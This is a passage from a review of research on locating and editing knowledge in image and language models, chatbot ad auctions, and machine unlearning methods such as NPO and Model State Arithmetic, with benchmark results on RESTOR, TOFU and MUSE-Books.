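Both papers describe their results as locating knowledge. Research on language models gives reason to doubt that finding a fact and changing it are the same problem. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to find which layers of GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, carried each of 652 facts. They then edited different layers to replace each fact with a falsehood, such as that a Spanish university is in Sweden, and measured how well each edit worked.

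The layers with strong tracing results were not the best ones to edit, contrary to what one would expect if a fact is best edited where it is stored. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the standard choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. With the main editing method, edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information that has built up in others. In their view, causal tracing shows where information is carried, but this does not settle where to intervene.

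Their experiments covered short factual statements in two language models, so the result may not hold for image models. The objection also applies less to LocoGen than to causal tracing, because LocoGen changes the input to the same key and value matrices that LocoEdit later rewrites, which makes the search and the edit nearly the same intervention. Even so, the search succeeded on DeepFloyd but the edit failed.

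The evidence that the knowledge is stored in these layers is weaker. LocoGen found that cross-attention layers control style in Stable Diffusion, whereas the earlier causal tracing study had found them mostly unimportant. The results are compatible because the tests are different. If a style appears only when two layers both receive the artist's name, restoring one of them in a damaged run has no effect, so causal tracing misses both. Withholding the name from both layers removes the style, so LocoGen finds them. LocoGen therefore shows that the name has to enter through those layers, but the weights that turn it into a style could be elsewhere in the network.

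It is also unclear how much the exact location matters for editing. Basu and colleagues give example images in which editing every layer produced wrong objects and facts, while editing the chosen layers worked. Zarei and colleagues compared their chosen blocks with retraining the whole model. In both cases, some of the benefit could come simply from changing fewer weights. A test closer to Hase and colleagues' would edit many other sets with the same number of layers and check whether the edits work best where the search gives the strongest result.

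Independent research supports the narrower claim that a few layers can control one kind of content. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) studied the words inside pictures, such as those on a shop sign. They generated a picture from one prompt but replaced a layer's keys and values with those from a second prompt containing a different word. The layers with the strongest effect on the written word were three of the 70 cross-attention layers in SD-XL, one of the 22 in DeepFloyd, and one of the 24 attention layers in Stable Diffusion 3, which is built on a transformer. These layers hold less than 1% of each model's weights. Changing them replaced the word and left most of the scene as it was.

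Staniszewski and colleagues copied keys and values because LocoGen's prompt swapping doesn't suit Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, where each layer also modifies the text it passes to the next. Their DeepFloyd result narrows the exception that Basu and Rezaei had found. The layers that control styles and facts in DeepFloyd vary with the prompt, but a single layer had by far the strongest effect on words written in the image across a set of prompts.

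## Language models, 2023–2026: advertising auctions and removing training data

Alongside the research on images, Rezaei worked with Hajiaghayi on delegated choice, the problem facing an employer who relies on recruiters. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, show that competition can protect the party delegating the choice, such as an agency choosing among researchers' grant proposals. Suppose one researcher's best proposal is worth 10 to the agency and the best from any rival is worth 8. If the researchers know each other's options, that researcher has to submit something worth at least 8 or risk losing. Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice*, show that when the problem repeats, the employer's average regret per round shrinks towards zero in some settings.

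*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) presents an auction for placing advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. For each passage, the program scores every advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the advertisement's relevance to the question. An advertisement's chance of selection is its share of the total score. In one test, a user asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. With a bid of 3 and a relevance of 0.87, a bookshop had a 54% chance, while a café with a bid of 2 and a relevance of 0.26 had an 11% chance. For each click, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so advertisers have no reason to misreport what a click is worth to them.

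The auction maximises the sum of *v* · *q* · log *x* over all advertisers, where *v* is the value of a click, *q* the relevance and *x* the chance of selection. The logarithm falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, so the best rule gives every relevant advertiser some chance of selection. In the experiment, a separate auction for each of three sentences earned 37% of the maximum possible revenue. Choosing three advertisements at once and letting the model place them earned 24%, but the text was slightly more similar to an answer without advertising (0.715 compared with 0.700).

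### Forgetting a falsehood and recovering the truth

Rezaei's main research on language models is about machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training examples, called the forget set. The unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen those examples, which is stricter than stopping it from talking about a subject.

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model had stopped producing the unwanted information and still did well on other subjects. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that if a false statement has displaced a true one, removing the false one's influence should bring the true one back. Rezaei did this work at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and a journal published the paper in 2025.

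The team collected 1,051 facts about 50 people, such as birthplaces and occupations, and replaced some of them with plausible falsehoods. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person, so each falsehood appeared about 60 times. Before training on these passages, Llama 3 8B answered 65.84% of the questions correctly. Training on passages with only the falsehoods lowered its accuracy to 61.46%. When each passage also contained 25 unrelated true statements, accuracy dropped to 44.45%, apparently because longer and more varied passages train a model more effectively.

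The team compared three unlearning methods. All of them received the false passages and some general web text, but no correct facts about the 50 people. Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making the unwanted text less likely. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on that text away from what they were. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) also makes the text less likely, but eases off as it succeeds. For a word with probability *P*, gradient ascent reduces log *P*, which has no lower limit, whereas NPO reduces

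(2/*β*) · log(1 + (*P*/*P*₀)ᵝ)

*P*₀ is the word's probability before unlearning, and *β* controls how NPO's push weakens as *P* falls. If *β* is 1, NPO and gradient ascent push log *P* down equally hard at the start. Once *P* has dropped to a tenth of *P*₀, NPO pushes with 18% of its initial force, while gradient ascent's force is unchanged.

In the most heavily corrupted model, NPO raised accuracy from 44.45% to 63.91%, close to the original level. The KL method left accuracy almost unchanged, and gradient ascent lowered it to 38.03%. In a slightly milder case, the team examined the facts that the model had known before the false training but got wrong afterwards. Gradient ascent removed the false answer for 88% of these facts, but it restored the correct answer for only 21%, and the model gave a new wrong answer for the other 66%. NPO restored the correct answer for 73%. Gradient ascent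 also destroyed 32% of the facts that had survived the false training, compared with 4% for NPO. Rezaei and colleagues attribute these differences to the methods' loss functions but leave the exact mechanism open.

NPO usually restored facts that the original model knew well, such as citizenship, but mostly failed to restore causes of death and awards. On another model, Mistral 7B, it regained less than half of the lost accuracy. All three methods failed when the team corrupted the model differently, by swapping names in thousands of Wikipedia passages. For instance, every "John" became the musician Quincy Jones. Accuracy on the five people affected fell from 67.28% to 30.86%, and no method raised it above 32.41%.

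The main test may have been easier than real unlearning. The training on falsehoods and the unlearning both changed only a small set of added weights, so the true facts were probably still in the model. Training on falsehoods about 25 of the people also reduced accuracy on the other 25 almost as much, so it seems to have changed how the model answered certain types of question more than what it remembered about each person.

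### Subtracting a forget vector

NPO and its rivals work only from the finished model. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, proposed Model State Arithmetic (MSA), which also uses a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set. They train a copy of that checkpoint on the forget set and record how much each weight changes. This list of changes is the forget vector. They then subtract a multiple of it from the final model:

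*θ*′ = *θ* − *α*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀)

Here *θ* stands for the final model's weights, *θ*₀ for the checkpoint's, *θ*₁ for the checkpoint's after training on the forget set, and *θ*′ for the unlearned model's. For example, if a model has two weights and training on the forget set moves the checkpoint from (1.2, 0.9) to (1.7, 0.7), the forget vector is (0.5, −0.2). Subtracting this vector from final weights of (2.0, 1.0), with a multiplier *α* of 1, gives the unlearned model weights of (1.5, 1.2).

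The example of the flats shows why the multiplier matters. The weight after both sales was 2.2, and a checkpoint from before the second sale would have a weight of 2. Training that checkpoint on the second sale alone moves it to 2.4, so the forget vector is 0.4. Subtracting all of it from 2.2 gives 1.8, which is too low, but subtracting half gives exactly 2, the weight that retraining would produce. If the team has examples of what the model should keep, they can calculate a second vector from them in the same way and add a multiple of it.

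An older method, task vectors, does the same subtraction but calculates the vector from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this gives a noisier estimate, because by then the model has mixed what it learned from the forget set with everything else it learned. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a different refinement of weight arithmetic outperformed training-based methods on harder unlearning tasks.

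### Results on TOFU, RESTOR and MUSE-Books

The team tested MSA on three benchmarks. One of them, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), starts with a model trained on facts about 200 invented authors, and the main test is to remove the facts about 20 of them. A reference model trained without those facts shows how the unlearned model should answer. GPT-4o classifies each of the unlearned model's answers as closest to the reference model's answer, the original fact or one of several wrong answers.

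MUSE-Books tests the removal of four books from a model trained on 29. One of its measures, privacy leakage, shows whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on those four. A score of 0 matches a reference model that never trained on them, and −100 means the traces are obvious. A positive score means the model shows even fewer traces of the books than the reference model does.

The table gives the results for OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers also publish its checkpoints. RMU disrupts the model's internal signals on unwanted text, GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other text, and SatImp gives some words more weight than others during unlearning.

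| Method | TOFU: original fact forgotten | TOFU: answer matches reference | TOFU: other authors retained | RESTOR: accuracy | MUSE-Books: privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 37.60% | −100 |
| Reference model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 49.76% | 0 |
| MSA, latest clean checkpoint | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 47.80% | 14.67 |
| MSA, earliest checkpoint tested | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 45.67% | 56.38 |
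| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 34.73% | −99.93 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 36.00% | −17.83 |
| GradDiff | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 21.28% | −9.47 |
| Task vectors | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 38.47% | −84.30 |
| SatImp | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 40.25% | −100 |

MSA did best on RESTOR, where it regained 84% of the lost accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B it regained 96%, reaching 63.95% against the reference model's 64.80%. NPO did far worse than in the original RESTOR experiments, raising the Llama model's accuracy only from 44.31% to 48.45%. The new tests used different models and ran NPO at half the earlier learning rate, which may explain part of MSA's lead.

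On TOFU, RMU beat MSA at both forgetting and retaining. But it rarely matched the reference model because it often made the model refuse to answer, and a refusal can reveal that someone asked for the information to be removed. RMU's forgetting may also be shallow. In a test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), brief retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy that RMU had removed.

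MSA matched the reference model on 42% of answers, the best score in the table but far too low to show that it reproduces the reference model's behaviour. The other answers weren't necessarily failures, because two models with no training data on an author might generate different made-up details. MSA also lost its advantage in a test of unlearning only two authors on a smaller Llama model, where NPO and task vectors each matched the reference model in 40% of cases, compared with 38% for the better version of MSA.

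Results on MUSE-Books were mixed. GradDiff came closest to zero leakage on OLMo but damaged the model's knowledge of the other books, scoring 0.45 compared with MSA's 0.65. On a Llama model, MSA had almost no leakage (−1.37), but NPO preserved slightly more knowledge of the other books.

### The age of the checkpoint

The OLMo model had trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before the team added the benchmark data. The earliest checkpoint they tried came after 500 billion tokens. Using it instead of the latest one lowered the RESTOR score by only about two percentage points. The team suggest that false facts change the weights in a distinctive way, which even an old checkpoint can reveal. On TOFU, the same checkpoint reduced the score for retaining other authors from 0.82 to 0.64, and on MUSE-Books it also damaged knowledge of the remaining books. The University of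 Maryland reported that MSA remained effective with checkpoints from very early in training, which is true of RESTOR but too strong as a general claim. On TOFU, checkpoints from 3.7 trillion tokens or later did about as well as the latest one.

A further experiment suggests that MSA may be less effective at removing text that appears on many websites. The team trained a small Llama model on TOFU, then on general web text, then on TOFU again. MSA worked best with checkpoints from before the first round of TOFU training, and later checkpoints left more of the unwanted information in the model. A widely copied article may enter training very early, so the only clean checkpoint could be one of the old ones that performed poorly on TOFU.

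### Objections and replies

Rezaei and colleagues point out that using a clean checkpoint as the final model would lose everything the model learned afterwards. They also tested whether the older methods would do equally well with a checkpoint, applying five of them to earlier checkpoints and transferring the resulting weight changes to the final model. This usually made the results worse. With NPO, for example, the score for retaining other authors fell from 0.92 to 0.71 or lower.

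They also acknowledge that earlier researchers had used past model states for unlearning. Some of those methods store every weight update or change the original training, while MSA needs only checkpoints that developers already save. Developers therefore benefit more than outsiders, who can use MSA only on models with suitable public checkpoints.

The team checked the AI judge by comparing 200 of its decisions with a person's and found 96% agreement, but all 200 concerned answers from a model unlearned with NPO. They also chose MSA's multiplier partly by how well the answers matched the reference model. The rival methods had the same help on TOFU, so the comparison there is reasonably fair. In practice, though, a developer would have to choose the multiplier without the reference model, because anyone who already had it wouldn't need unlearning. The team also concede that the models may have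 seen some of the books in MUSE-Books during their original training, in which case neither the checkpoint nor the reference model was completely free of them.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object to scores based on fixed reference answers. Their main example is TOFU's forget quality, which compares the probabilities two models assign to a set of prepared answers. Gradient ascent improved this score from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is perfect, but the model still repeated original answers word for word. They propose comparing the full range of answers that two models would produce. By that measure, several common methods, including NPO, left the model further from the reference model than it was before unlearning.

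Their experiments did not include MSA. Rezaei and Saberi's team had also found forget quality too sensitive, and relied mainly on answers the model wrote. This avoids the failure in Cho and colleagues' example, but the team's judge still works from one set of questions and a short list of possible answers. A model could pass that test and still reveal the forgotten information when someone phrases the question differently.

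### Keeping models correctable

In a 2026 University of Maryland news story, Rezaei said that AI models "shouldn't be permanent black boxes that can never be corrected" after training. Rezaei also said that the method can precisely remove harmful or sensitive information while preserving what the model learned from everything else, and called this a critical step towards AI that people can trust. The RESTOR results support the claim of precision better than the TOFU results do. The university calls Rezaei the paper's lead author, but the paper lists Rezaei and Saberi as equal first authors.

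Rezaei and colleagues also ask developers to record when a model is trained on each piece of information. Some developers already keep searchable indexes of their training data, which help trace where a model's output came from. With the added records, someone handling a deletion request could look up when the model was first trained on a document and choose the latest checkpoint from before that point.
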